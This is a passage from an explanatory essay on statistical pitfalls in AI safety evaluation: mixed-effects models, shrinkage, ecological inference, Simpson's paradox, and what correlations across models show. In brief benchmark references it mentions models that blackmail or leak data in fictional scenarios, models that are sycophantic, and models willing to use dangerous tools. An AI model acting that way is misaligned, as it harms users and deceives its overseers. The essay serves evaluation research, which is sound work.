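Nadaf calculated most of the intervals by resampling whole prompts, much as the evaluation group METR does with task families. But resampling prompts can't measure how much retraining the model would change the result, so comparisons between separately trained models needed an extra term. Each further source of variation needs another correction, unless the evaluator models all the sources together.

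A mixed-effects model does this by giving each level its own term. For the failure rate $p_{mcj}$ of AI model $m$ on prompt $j$ in category $c$, it could be

$$\log\frac{p_{mcj}}{1-p_{mcj}} = \mu + \alpha_m + u_c + \delta_{cj}, \qquad u_c \sim N(0,\tau^2), \quad \delta_{cj} \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of failure, which keeps every rate between 0% and 100%. The constant $\mu$ sets the overall level. The term $\alpha_m$ is a fixed effect because the evaluator wants to know about these particular AI models. The terms $u_c$ and $\delta_{cj}$ are random effects because the evaluator treats the categories and prompts as samples from a larger population. Clark criticized researchers for not treating words as random effects.

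The fitted spreads, $\tau$ and $\sigma$, are often more informative than the average. Suppose the median prompt in a category has a failure rate of 2% and $\sigma$ is 2. About two thirds of the prompts would then have failure rates between 0.3% and 13%. A user with a new request in that category would learn much more from this range than from the 2%. The same fit also gives a rate for each tested prompt and each AI model.

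*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that a linear version of this approach reproduces Miller's clustered formula when every pair of questions in a cluster is equally correlated. The paper also applies the approach to six language models and 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. With a term for the subject alone, the standard error of a difference between two models was 1.57 points. Adding a term for the individual question reduced it to 1.30, because all six models had answered the same questions and the analysis could separate question difficulty from model ability. Leaving out a level can therefore reduce precision as well as overstate it.

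Mixed-effects models now have some official support. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST has summarised, fitted them to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST reports that the mixed-effects estimates of performance on the wider population of questions were similar to those from simpler methods, with narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, some of which evaluators can check.

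### Partial pooling

An evaluator who wants a failure rate for each category could use each category's own data, which may be very noisy, or give every category the overall average, which ignores real differences. Partial pooling combines the two:

$$\text{pooled estimate} = \bar p + \lambda_c(\hat p_c - \bar p), \qquad \lambda_c = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v/n_c}$$

Here $\hat p_c$ is the category's observed rate, $n_c$ is its number of prompts, each with one response, and $v$ is the variance of a single response. In this simpler version, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the categories' true failure rates, not of their log-odds. The weight $\lambda_c$ approaches 1 when a category has many prompts or when categories differ widely, and 0 when categories barely differ. If $\lambda_c = 1$ for every category, the result is the usual table of category rates, and if $\lambda_c = 0$ for every category,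 it is a single score shared by all of them.

The weight isn't arbitrary. The observed rate differs from the true rate by random error with variance $v/n_c$, and the overall average differs from it by real variation with variance $\tau^2$. The average squared error of the combination is

$$(1-\lambda_c)^2\tau^2 + \lambda_c^2\,\frac{v}{n_c}$$

and the formula for $\lambda_c$ gives its minimum.

In this example, the overall failure rate is 10%, the standard deviation between categories is 5 percentage points, and the response variance is 0.09 (0.1 × 0.9). Each category in the table has an observed rate of 30%.

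| Failures | Observed rate | Weight on the category's own data | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 22% | 14% |
| 12 of 40 | 30% | 53% | 21% |
| 72 of 240 | 30% | 87% | 27% |

A category with an ordinary failure rate could easily produce three failures in ten prompts by chance, but not 72 in 240. Modelling all levels together therefore pulls the estimate for the smaller category more strongly toward the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. Shrinkage reduces the typical error from 9.5 percentage points to 4.4 with ten prompts, but only from 1.9 to 1.8 with 240.

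The idea of modelling all levels together is older than language model evaluations. In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) compared pairs of classifiers on many datasets and found that analysing the datasets jointly gave a lower estimation error than averaging each dataset's results separately.

### HiBayES and the joint testing exercise

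HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's framework (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), combines mixed-effects models, partial pooling and Bayesian inference. It is designed for data in which responses are nested within questions, questions within subdomains, and subdomains within domains. It works on individual scores, so evaluators don't have to average repeated attempts first, as they usually would for a t-test. Partial pooling also means that a low score on one reasoning benchmark informs the estimate for another.

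One of their examples is a developer who becomes concerned when a model passes more than 25% of the tasks in a test of dangerous capabilities. A score of 25.1% is hardly more worrying than 24.9%, and either could be on the wrong side of the threshold by chance. A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the true rate is above 25%, and the developer can decide in advance what probability is too high.

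Luettgau and colleagues say that the estimates remain stable with fewer than 20 data points, which matters because a single agentic task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. But a stable estimate can still be inaccurate. In the table above, the overall average has 78% of the weight in the estimate for the category with ten prompts, so that estimate is stable mainly because the category's own data have little influence on it.

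Government institutes from eight countries and the European Commission used HiBayES in the cybersecurity half of a joint test of AI agents, but not in the half that tested agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that two open models, E and F, attempted 40 cybersecurity tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from Intercode, with ten attempts per task in the standard setup. The institutes then varied the temperature, the token limit, the instructions and the available tools.

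The researchers fitted several statistical models and kept the one that best matched the data. That model grouped tasks within benchmarks and partially pooled the effects of the two AI models. Adding another level above the benchmarks made the fit slightly worse, so more levels aren't automatically better. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on success, and Model E tended to do better than Model F. Higher temperatures lowered Model E's success but not Model F's. Changing the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect.

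Simpler comparisons in the same report suggest that the last result may be too reassuring. With instructions to reason step by step, Model E's success rate on Intercode fell from 67.5% to 62.0%, while Model F's fell only from 56.5% to 55.6%. Removing one of the tools also hurt E more. The chosen statistical model let temperature affect the two AI models differently, but apparently gave each change of instructions or tools a single effect for both. That averaging could have hidden a real effect on E alone. With only two AI models and two benchmarks, there was also little data on how much results vary between models or between benchmarks, so the priors must have influenced the pooling.

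### What shrinkage can conceal

The most serious safety objection to pooling is that a small category may really be dangerous. A developer who investigates every category above 20% would follow up on a category with three failures in ten prompts if the report gave the observed rate of 30%, but not if it gave only the pooled estimate of 14%. New types of harm often have the fewest prompts, so pooling shrinks their estimates the most.

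The pooled estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of true rates across categories, which ten prompts can't test. If that distribution is a bell curve with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 points, a true rate of 30% is four standard deviations out. A rate that high has almost no probability before any data are collected, and even after the three failures its probability is less than one in a thousand.

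Suppose instead that 95% of categories fail 9% of the time, and the other 5% have a serious weakness and fail 30% of the time. The mean is still about 10% and the standard deviation about 4.6 points, almost the same as before. After three failures in ten, the estimated rate is again 14%, but there is now a 24% chance that the category has the serious weakness. A report that gave only the pooled estimate would look identical in the two cases, although the developer should be far more worried in the second.

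Strong priors can largely determine the result. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give an example with two models and three tasks. The models tied on two large tasks, and Model B got 115 of 200 questions right on a small one, against 100 for Model A. Resampling the data left it uncertain which model was better. A Bayesian analysis with strong priors correctly found that B was better. But those priors already put B 2.5 points ahead and carried as much weight as about 4,000 imaginary questions per task. If the models had tied on all three tasks, the analysis would still have given B a lead about nine tenths as large. Longjohn and colleagues present this as a way to use real prior knowledge, and they chose much weaker priors for their analysis of actual benchmark results. A developer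 confident that its new model is safer could use the same method and get that result mostly from its own priors.

Fitting can go wrong even without a prior. In an early simulation by Mandujano Reyes, the software estimated the variation between clusters as zero, although the data were simulated with clusters. An evaluator who trusted that estimate would have treated every question as independent.

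Supporters of joint modelling can answer much of this by publishing the observed rate, the number of prompts and the pooled estimate side by side. A reader who sees "3 of 10, 30% observed, 14% pooled" knows that the category needs more testing. The evaluator can also repeat the analysis with other priors and distributions, and check the statistical model's predictions against responses that weren't used to fit it. Seah and colleagues plotted their model's predicted success rates next to the observed ones. Mandujano Reyes suggests comparing the mixed-effects result with Miller's formula, since a disagreement may mean that results within some clusters are much more alike than within others. Evaluators should also ask whether the categories belong in one pool. In HarmBench, copyright items behaved so differently from the rest that the other categories are a poor guide to them.

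For a small category with severe potential harm, writing more prompts is better than refining the statistics. If 30 more prompts brought the total to 12 failures in 40, the version with two types of category would put the chance of a serious weakness at about 98%. The bell curve would still give a pooled estimate of 21%, and such a large gap from the observed rate of 30% would be a good reason to stop using it.

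## When a pattern across models fails for single responses

Modelling all the levels together requires the individual responses, but readers of published evaluations often have only a few totals for each model. They can still compare those totals across models, and might find that models that add warnings to more of their answers also give harmful answers more often. Even so, an answer with a warning may well be no more likely to be harmful than one without. Concluding otherwise from the totals alone would be an example of the ecological fallacy. The name comes from sociology, where "ecological" data describe areas rather than people.

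### Robinson's census figures

The classic demonstration is by the sociologist W. S. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*. Using the 1930 US census, Robinson calculated the percentage of people aged ten or over who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate in each of nine regions. The correlation between the two percentages was 0.946 across the regions and 0.773 across the 48 states. But among the 97 million individuals in the same data, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only 0.203. About 16% of Black people and 3% of white people were illiterate, so the relation was real but much weaker among individuals than across regions.

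In a second comparison, the correlation across groups had the opposite sign from the correlation among individuals. Regions with more immigrants had less illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.619 across regions and −0.526 across states (corrected to −0.46 in 2011). Among individuals the correlation was +0.118, because about 10% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3% of the native-born. Immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate.

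Robinson listed several well-known studies that had used correlations across areas to learn about individuals, usually because no individual data existed, and concluded that this substitution isn't valid. The sociologist Hanan Selvin named the mistake the ecological fallacy in 1958, in an article about Émile Durkheim's research on suicide. Durkheim had found higher suicide rates in mostly Protestant places, but this doesn't show that Protestants were the ones killing themselves. *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (Gelman, 2011) quotes two psychometricians who trace the idea back further, to a 1939 paper by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike.

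### Warnings and harm in three invented models

Here are three invented models with 100 responses each. Treat the counts as exact rates, so that sampling error doesn't complicate the example.

| Model | Harmful, with a warning | Harmful, without a warning | Responses with a warning | Harmful overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 20% | 9% |
| B | 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 50% | 25% |
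| C | 32 of 80 (40%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 80% | 43% |

Across the three models, the percentage of responses with a warning and the percentage that are harmful have a correlation of 0.999. Yet within every model, responses with a warning are less often harmful than responses without one. Pooling all 300 responses also makes warnings seem to go with harm, which is an example of Simpson's paradox. Someone using Model C who trusted the correlation would be more suspicious of answers with warnings, even though the answers without warnings are harmful more often, over half the time.

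This pattern could arise if Model C's developer taught it to answer dangerous requests with a warning, while Model A's developer taught it to refuse them. Within each model, answers with warnings may still be more careful than answers without them. Even the comparison within a model doesn't show that warnings make answers safer, since a model may add them when a request is easier to answer safely.

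### Splitting the covariance

The covariance of two quantities measures how they vary together, and we can split it into a part within models and a part between them. For response $i$ of model $m$, let $x_{mi}$ be 1 if the response has a warning and $y_{mi}$ be 1 if it is harmful, and 0 otherwise. Let $\bar x_m$ and $\bar y_m$ be the model's averages, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ the averages over all $N$ responses. The distance of a response from the overall average is its distance from its own model's average plus that model's distance from the overall average:

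$$x_{mi}-\bar x = (x_{mi}-\bar x_m) + (\bar x_m-\bar x)$$

The same holds for $y$. Multiplying the two expressions and averaging over all the responses produces four terms. Two of them are zero, because the distances of a model's responses from its own average always add up to zero. With $n_m$ responses from model $m$, what remains is

$$\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{m,i}(x_{mi}-\bar x)(y_{mi}-\bar y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{m,i}(x_{mi}-\bar x_m)(y_{mi}-\bar y_m)}_{\text{within models}} + \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{m}n_m(\bar x_m-\bar x)(\bar y_m-\bar y)}_{\text{between models}}$$

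In the example, the total of 0.015 is the sum of −0.019 within models and +0.034 between models. A correlation across models uses only the between-model term. The within-model term can have either sign without affecting that correlation, so the relation within models can be the opposite of the relation across them.

Correlations across groups also tend to be larger because a correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and averages vary much less than individual responses. Among the 300 responses, the standard deviations are 0.50 for warnings and 0.44 for harm, and the correlation is 0.015 / (0.50 × 0.44), or about 0.07. Averaging by model removes 76% of the variance in warnings and 90% of the variance in harm, which reduces the standard deviations to 0.245 and 0.139. The covariance of the model averages is 0.034, so their correlation is 0.999.

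Robinson put both effects into one equation. In a slightly rearranged form,

$$r = \eta_x\eta_y\,r_e + \sqrt{(1-\eta_x^2)(1-\eta_y^2)}\;r_w$$

Here $r$ is the correlation among all individuals, $r_e$ the correlation across groups, and $r_w$ the correlation within groups. The shares of the variance in $x$ and $y$ that lie between groups are $\eta_x^2$ and $\eta_y^2$, which are 24% and 10% in the example. The equation then gives 0.156 × 0.999 − 0.827 × 0.105, which is again 0.07. The correlation across models is almost perfect, but its weight is only 0.156. Merging areas usually cancels out more of the individual variation, which is how Robinson explained why the nine regions gave a higher correlation than the 48 states.

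### Estimating the hidden rates from totals

Political scientists often face this problem because ballots are secret. They know how each district voted and who lives there, but they must estimate how each group voted. American courts have used such estimates in voting-rights cases. An evaluator who knows only the last two columns of the table faces the same problem.

The statistician Leo Goodman proposed a simple method in the 1950s. Let $w_m$ be the share of model $m$'s responses with a warning that are harmful, and $u_m$ the share of those without one. By definition,

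$$\bar y_m = w_m\,\bar x_m + u_m\,(1-\bar x_m)$$

If $w$ and $u$ are the same for every model, this becomes the straight line $\bar y_m = u + (w-u)\,\bar x_m$. An evaluator can fit the line to the totals and read off $u$ where no response has a warning and $w$ where every response does. In the example, the fitted slope is 0.567 and the intercept is −0.027, so the estimated harm rate is about 54% for responses with a warning and −3% for responses without one.

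The mistake is obvious here because a negative rate is impossible. If the estimates had been 54% and 3%, an evaluator could not have detected it from the totals. The straight line also fits almost perfectly, but *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* (2018) criticises researchers for offering such measures of fit as validation. Suppose that in every model, responses with warnings had a harm rate 10 points lower than responses without them, but that both rates rose by 6.67 points for every 10-point rise across models in the share of responses with warnings. The totals would lie exactly on a line with the same slope of 0.567, so an evaluator who looked only at the line could not separate the two effects.

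Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis suggested a more cautious method in 1953, which finds every rate that is compatible with the totals. Model A gave 20 responses with a warning and nine harmful responses. At one extreme, none of the nine had a warning, and at the other, all nine did. The harm rate among Model A's responses with a warning is therefore between 0% and 9/20, or 45%. In general,

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\bar y_m-(1-\bar x_m)}{\bar x_m}\right) \le w_m \le \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\bar y_m}{\bar x_m}\right)$$

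| Model | With a warning: possible | Actual | Without a warning: possible | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% to 45% | 5% | 0% to 11% | 10% |
| B | 0% to 50% | 20% | 0% to 50% | 30% |
| C | 29% to 54% | 40% | 0% to 100% | 55% |

The bounds assume nothing about how the models behave, and they also rule out Goodman's other estimate, since 54% is just above Model C's upper limit of 53.75%. But they don't determine whether warnings are associated with more harm or less. Warnings are associated with less harm if at most one of Model A's nine harmful responses had a warning, and with more harm if two or more did.

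The political scientist Gary King combined the two methods in 1997. His method treats each group's pair of rates as a draw from a common distribution and restricts every pair to values that the group's totals allow. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) explains that Goodman and King start from the same identity, but King assumes a particular distribution, which gives him an estimate for each group. In the example, this restriction would rule out the −3%, but the method probably wouldn't fix the order. Rates near 50% with a warning and 0% without one nearly fit all three models, so a common distribution would pull the estimates toward those rates.

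Researchers disagree about whether the totals can reveal such problems. *Ignoramus Ignorabimus On Uncertainty in Ecological Inference* (2008) argues that no statistical technique can test the assumptions behind these methods, but that researchers can still put bounds on the possible error. By contrast, *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* describes tests for rates that vary with a group's composition. Those tests require their own assumptions about how the rates vary, so the problem of untested assumptions largely remains.

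Weaker assumptions can still narrow the bounds. *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (2018) allows each rate to vary linearly with the group's composition, and combines the resulting bounds with those of Duncan and Davis. In most of the paper's selected datasets, the combined bounds were much narrower and still contained the true value. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) assumes only the direction of certain relationships. If an evaluator had good reason to think that models that warn more often are more harmful both in responses with a warning and in responses without one, the 57-point gap on Goodman's line would be an upper bound rather than an estimate. The true gap across all 300 responses is six points.

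### Longer reasoning, missing disclaimers and automatic judges

A real reversal appears in a study of how long models should reason. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) gave four models the same competition math problems and 20 attempts at each. The first two columns below use a randomly chosen attempt at each problem, and the last two use the shortest and the longest.

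| Model | Average reasoning length (tokens) | Accuracy | Accuracy, shortest attempt | Accuracy, longest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-32B | 11,218 | 55.5% | 60.0% | 37.8% |
| LN-Super-49B | 12,270 | 47.7% | 63.4% | 28.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 14,685 | 68.9% | 71.1% | 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 18,954 | 78.2% | 83.3% | 58.9% |

Across the four models, average answer length and accuracy correlate at about 0.9. Someone who saw only the averages might pick the longest of several answers to the same problem, which would be the worst choice for all four models. The models used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, so a long answer is partly a sign of a hard problem. Comparing attempts at the same problem removes the effect of difficulty. This comparison doesn't show that cutting an answer short would make it correct, because a model may write more after it has made a mistake.

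Medical disclaimers are close to the invented example, but the available data compare models, not single responses. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models on 1,500 medical images and counted how often their responses included a disclaimer that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice. Across models, the correlation between diagnostic accuracy and disclaimer rate was −0.64. The average disclaimer rate also fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models, so the correlation may exist only because newer models were more accurate and their developers cared less about disclaimers.

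A patient can't infer from this that an answer without a disclaimer is more likely to be right. Sharma and colleagues leave it to future research whether models drop disclaimers when they are more confident. They found that the same models added disclaimers more often to high-risk images, such as mammograms that suggest cancer, than to low-risk ones. Within each model, answers with disclaimers could therefore be wrong more often if high-risk images are harder to read, or less often if they are easier.

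Automatic judges that label responses can also match people's rankings of systems while disagreeing with them about single responses. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites research on conversational systems in which automatic measures ranked the systems exactly as people did, while agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a test of local knowledge, one judge model's scores for whole systems correlated above 0.95 with human scores on most text questions. For single answers, judges of this type had correlations of around 0.6 to 0.8. Many of a judge's errors cancel out when its scores are averaged. A developer who has checked a judge only against rankings of models therefore has little reason to trust it to decide which individual responses to block.

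### What *Safetywashing* showed about models

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known use of correlations across models in AI safety. It examined which safety benchmarks could let developers present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. It combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum that varied most between models. It then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark, oriented so that a higher score means safer.

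| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
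| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks dangerous biological knowledge | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability, which is good evidence for a claim about models. If a developer releases a more capable model that does better on TruthfulQA, a reader should expect that improvement anyway and give the developer little credit for safety work.

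The paper also says that developers can raise scores on benchmarks such as TruthfulQA simply by making a model more capable or using more computing power in training. Correlations between different models can't establish this, because it is a claim about what would happen to one model. In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that more capable models usually came out later and may have had more safety training. If so, the correlations might reflect the history of the field more than the benchmarks. Co-author adamk agreed that the correlations aren't causal and depend on the choice of models, and thought the method makes most sense within a single class or family of models.

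The correlations also don't show how a single model's behavior varies across prompts. More capable models were more sycophantic on average, but a given model could still be least sycophantic on the subjects it knows best. Testing this would require the model's answers on many subjects and a measure of how much it knows about each.

*Safetywashing* itself contains a good example of a measure that works within one model and misleads across models. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. If a model is right with probability $P(c)$ when its confidence is $c$, the score for right and wrong answers is

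$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{E\big[(P(c)-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{E\big[P(c)(1-P(c))\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

A model that is always 90% confident and right 80% of the time has a Brier score of 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, which is worse. When researchers compare ways of calibrating one model, its accuracy usually changes little, so the Brier score mostly reflects calibration. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.955 with performance on the Brier score, but 0.20 with performance on a measure of calibration error alone.

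### Later correlations between capability and safety

More recent studies have found that such correlations change a lot with the choice of models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two safety tests for AI agents. One measures how often a model recognises harmless behavior as harmless, and the other measures how little of a harmful task it completes. The two scores had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18. A quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

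Wang and colleagues also compared scores on tests of knowledge with how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. More knowledgeable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40. The data are too noisy to show that the relation weakened. Within the six developers that had at least four models each, the correlations were positive for some and negative for others, and averaged −0.14. The within-developer correlations between knowledge and resisting jailbreaks averaged +0.26. These within-developer figures are the most relevant to adamk's suggestion, but they are weak evidence because there are so few models per developer.

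Comparing models within a family removes some of the differences between developers. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about how human rights apply to people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 higher on avoiding harm. *PropensityBench* (2025) also found that capability and safety were largely unrelated across models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models it tested and among the most willing to use dangerous tools, while the similarly capable Claude 4 Sonnet was much less willing.

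Other researchers report that more capable models are riskier. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists several benchmarks with that result but does not independently check the results. It also reports that different benchmarks give the same models contradictory rankings. There may be no general relation between capability and safety, since each term covers many different behaviors.

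Examining individual responses can explain some of the confusion. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight models that operate a phone for the user. A model that fails to do anything relevant at a risky moment causes no harm, so it may look safe without having made a safe choice. General capability had a correlation of 0.906 with taking a relevant action, but only 0.239 with choosing safely once the model acted. With eight models, the second correlation is indistinguishable from zero. MobileAgent 3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored about 53% on general capability, yet when they took a relevant action, they chose safely 31.4% and 88.0% of the time, respectively. These rates can't be calculated from a total that counts inaction as safe.

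Researchers can also experiment on a single model. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes changing a model's personality while checking that its score on a capability test stays constant. If its score on a safety benchmark still changes, the benchmark is probably measuring something other than capability. A correlation across models can't provide that evidence because models differ in many other ways.

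### When a pattern across models is enough

Many questions are about models rather than single responses. A company choosing between the three invented models should prefer Model A, which is harmful in 9% of its responses, over Model C at 43%, whatever the warnings mean. A regulator who can easily count warnings but can't judge harm could reasonably inspect Model C first. Research funders who want to know which safety problems are likely to persist in more capable models can also start from correlations like those in *Safetywashing*, provided that future models resemble past ones. According to a Harvard Medical School article about a later re-examination of Robinson's study, researchers have overinterpreted Robinson's simple point and now routinely accuse group-level analysis of the ecological fallacy. The re-examination accepts Robinson's calculations but objects to the wider suspicion of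 group-level analysis.

A relation across models carries over to single responses if the harm rates with and without a warning do not tend to rise or fall with a model's share of warnings. Goodman's line then gives the right difference on average, though the correlation across models may be much larger than the one among responses. The invented example fails this condition badly because both harm rates rise steeply from Model A to Model C. Robinson showed that the two correlations can be equal only if the correlation within groups is at least as large as the correlation among all individuals, and thought that this almost never happens in real data.

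The correlation between groups matches the correlation between individual responses, on average, when the grouping is unrelated to either warnings or harm. If someone shuffled the 300 responses into random groups, the correlation between the group percentages would average about 0.07, the same as for individual responses, though with only a few groups any one result could be far off. Models are not random groups, because a developer's choices affect both how often a model warns and how often it causes harm.

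Totals also narrow down a rate when a model almost always behaves the same way. If a model adds a warning to 98 of 100 responses and 20 of the 100 are harmful, the harm rate among responses with a warning must be between 18.4% and 20.4%. But the rate for the two responses without a warning could be anything from 0% to 100%, so we can't tell from the totals whether responses with a warning are harmful more or less often than those without.

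Unlike political scientists studying secret ballots, evaluators can examine individual responses, so they could label a random sample for both warnings and harm. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) describes methods that combine a sample of individual records with known totals. For Model C, about 170 independent responses with warnings and 170 without would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap between harm rates of 40% and 55%. For Model A, where harm is rarer and the gap is smaller, it would take about 430 of each.

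## When pooling reverses or hides a difference

An evaluator who has labelled every response can still make errors when combining the labels. In Simpson's paradox, one model does better than another in every subgroup but worse in the pooled data. The statistician Edward Simpson described such cases in 1951, and Udny Yule described related ones in 1903. The reversal is possible because a pooled rate is a weighted average of the subgroup rates, and the weights can differ between the two models.

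### The Berkeley admissions data

The usual example is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. About 44% of the men who applied got in, compared with 35% of the women. But when the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues looked at each department separately, they found little sign of favoring men. In the six largest departments, women had the higher admission rate in four and trailed men by three or four points in the other two. The main difference was in where people applied. Among applicants to these six departments, 51% of the men applied to the two that admitted more than 60% of their applicants, compared with 7% of the women.

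Across the six departments, the admission rate was 45% for men and 30% for women. Standardising both sexes to the department mix of all applicants removes the effect of where they applied, and the rates become 39% for men and 43% for women. Strictly speaking, this isn't Simpson's paradox, because men did slightly better in two departments.

### Two models with different prompts

In this invented safety test, some requests ask directly for something harmful, and others are adversarial, meaning someone wrote them to get around a refusal.

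| Failures | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 1 of 100 (1%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| Adversarial requests | 270 of 900 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| **Pooled** | 271 of 1,000 (**27.1%**) | 58 of 1,000 (**5.8%**) |
| **Equal weight for each type** | **15.5%** | **21%** |

Model P is safer on both types of request, yet its pooled failure rate is almost five times as high. This is Simpson's paradox in the strict sense, as was the pooled result for warnings in the previous section. If a share $a$ of a model's requests is adversarial, the pooled failure rates are

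$$\text{P: } 0.01 + 0.29a \qquad\qquad \text{Q: } 0.02 + 0.38a$$

P has the lower rate whenever $a$ is the same for both, but here $a$ is 0.9 for P and 0.1 for Q. A much smaller difference in $a$ would also make P look worse. If 10% of Q's requests are adversarial, the ranking reverses once about 17% of P's requests are adversarial.

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to separate the two influences. Let $w_c$ and $v_c$ be the shares of P's and Q's prompts in category $c$, and $p_c$ and $q_c$ the failure rates there. The difference between the pooled rates is then

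$$\bar p - \bar q = \sum_c \frac{w_c+v_c}{2}\,(p_c-q_c) \;+\; \sum_c (w_c-v_c)\,\frac{p_c+q_c}{2}$$

The sum on the left comes from how the models behave, and the sum on the right comes from the mix of prompts. In the example, the sums are −5.5 and +26.8 points, which add up to the pooled gap of 21.3 points.

Pooling can also cause two related errors without reversing a difference. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) describes Yule's association paradox as a difference that appears in the pooled data but not in any subgroup. If P and Q both failed on 1% of direct requests and 30% of adversarial ones, the same two mixes would give them pooled failure rates of 27.1% and 3.9%. In the amalgamation paradox, the pooled difference is larger or smaller than the difference in every subgroup. Swapping the two mixes in the original example would give P a rate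 of 3.9% and Q a rate of 36.2%. P, the safer model, would then look safer by 32 points, although the gaps within the two request types are only one and ten points.

Common weights remove all three errors, but someone has to choose the weights. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends deriving the averaging rule from the estimand and reporting the uncertainty for small groups. Reporting the uncertainty matters here because standardising gives small groups more influence. P's rate on direct requests comes from one failure in 100 responses, and Q's rate on adversarial requests also comes from only 100 responses. If all the responses are independent, the standard error is about 2.6 points for the 5.5-point gap with equal weights and 1.1 points for the one-point gap on direct requests. The data are therefore only weak evidence that P is safer on direct requests.

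### Why a shared set of prompts prevents a reversal

If both models answer the same prompts and the score gives each category the same weight $w_c$ for both, the difference between their scores is

$$\sum_c w_c\,p_c - \sum_c w_c\,q_c = \sum_c w_c\,(p_c-q_c)$$

When P has the lower failure rate in every category, no term on the right is positive, so P's score must also be lower. The overall gap lies between the smallest and the largest category gap. Simpson's paradox therefore cannot occur between two models that answered every prompt in a fixed benchmark, whether the evaluator reports a micro-average or a macro-average. If the two averages disagree about which model is safer, each model must be safer in at least one category.

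Pooling can reverse a difference only if prompts are weighted differently for each model. Adaptive testing does this deliberately. It favors prompts that each model is about as likely to pass as to fail, so safe and unsafe models both fail about half the time. Item response theory corrects for this, but human testers often adapt their prompts without a correction. When a model refuses direct requests, they soon switch to adversarial ones, so the strictest model gets the hardest test.

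Missing responses can have the same effect. Suppose P and Q each receive 500 direct and 500 adversarial requests, but a filter on Q's service blocks 450 of the adversarial ones, and the evaluator discards those as errors. At the failure rates in the table, Q would fail on 30 of the remaining 550 requests (5.5%) and P on 155 of 1,000 (15.5%). Q's filtered product does have a lower failure rate, 3% if blocked requests count as safe, but the result is wrong as a comparison of the two models.

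Pooled scores from production traffic nearly always weight types of requests differently for each model, because each model's users send a different mix. The weights can also differ between dates if the evaluation's designers replaced easy prompts between releases.

### Cancellation and changes of rank

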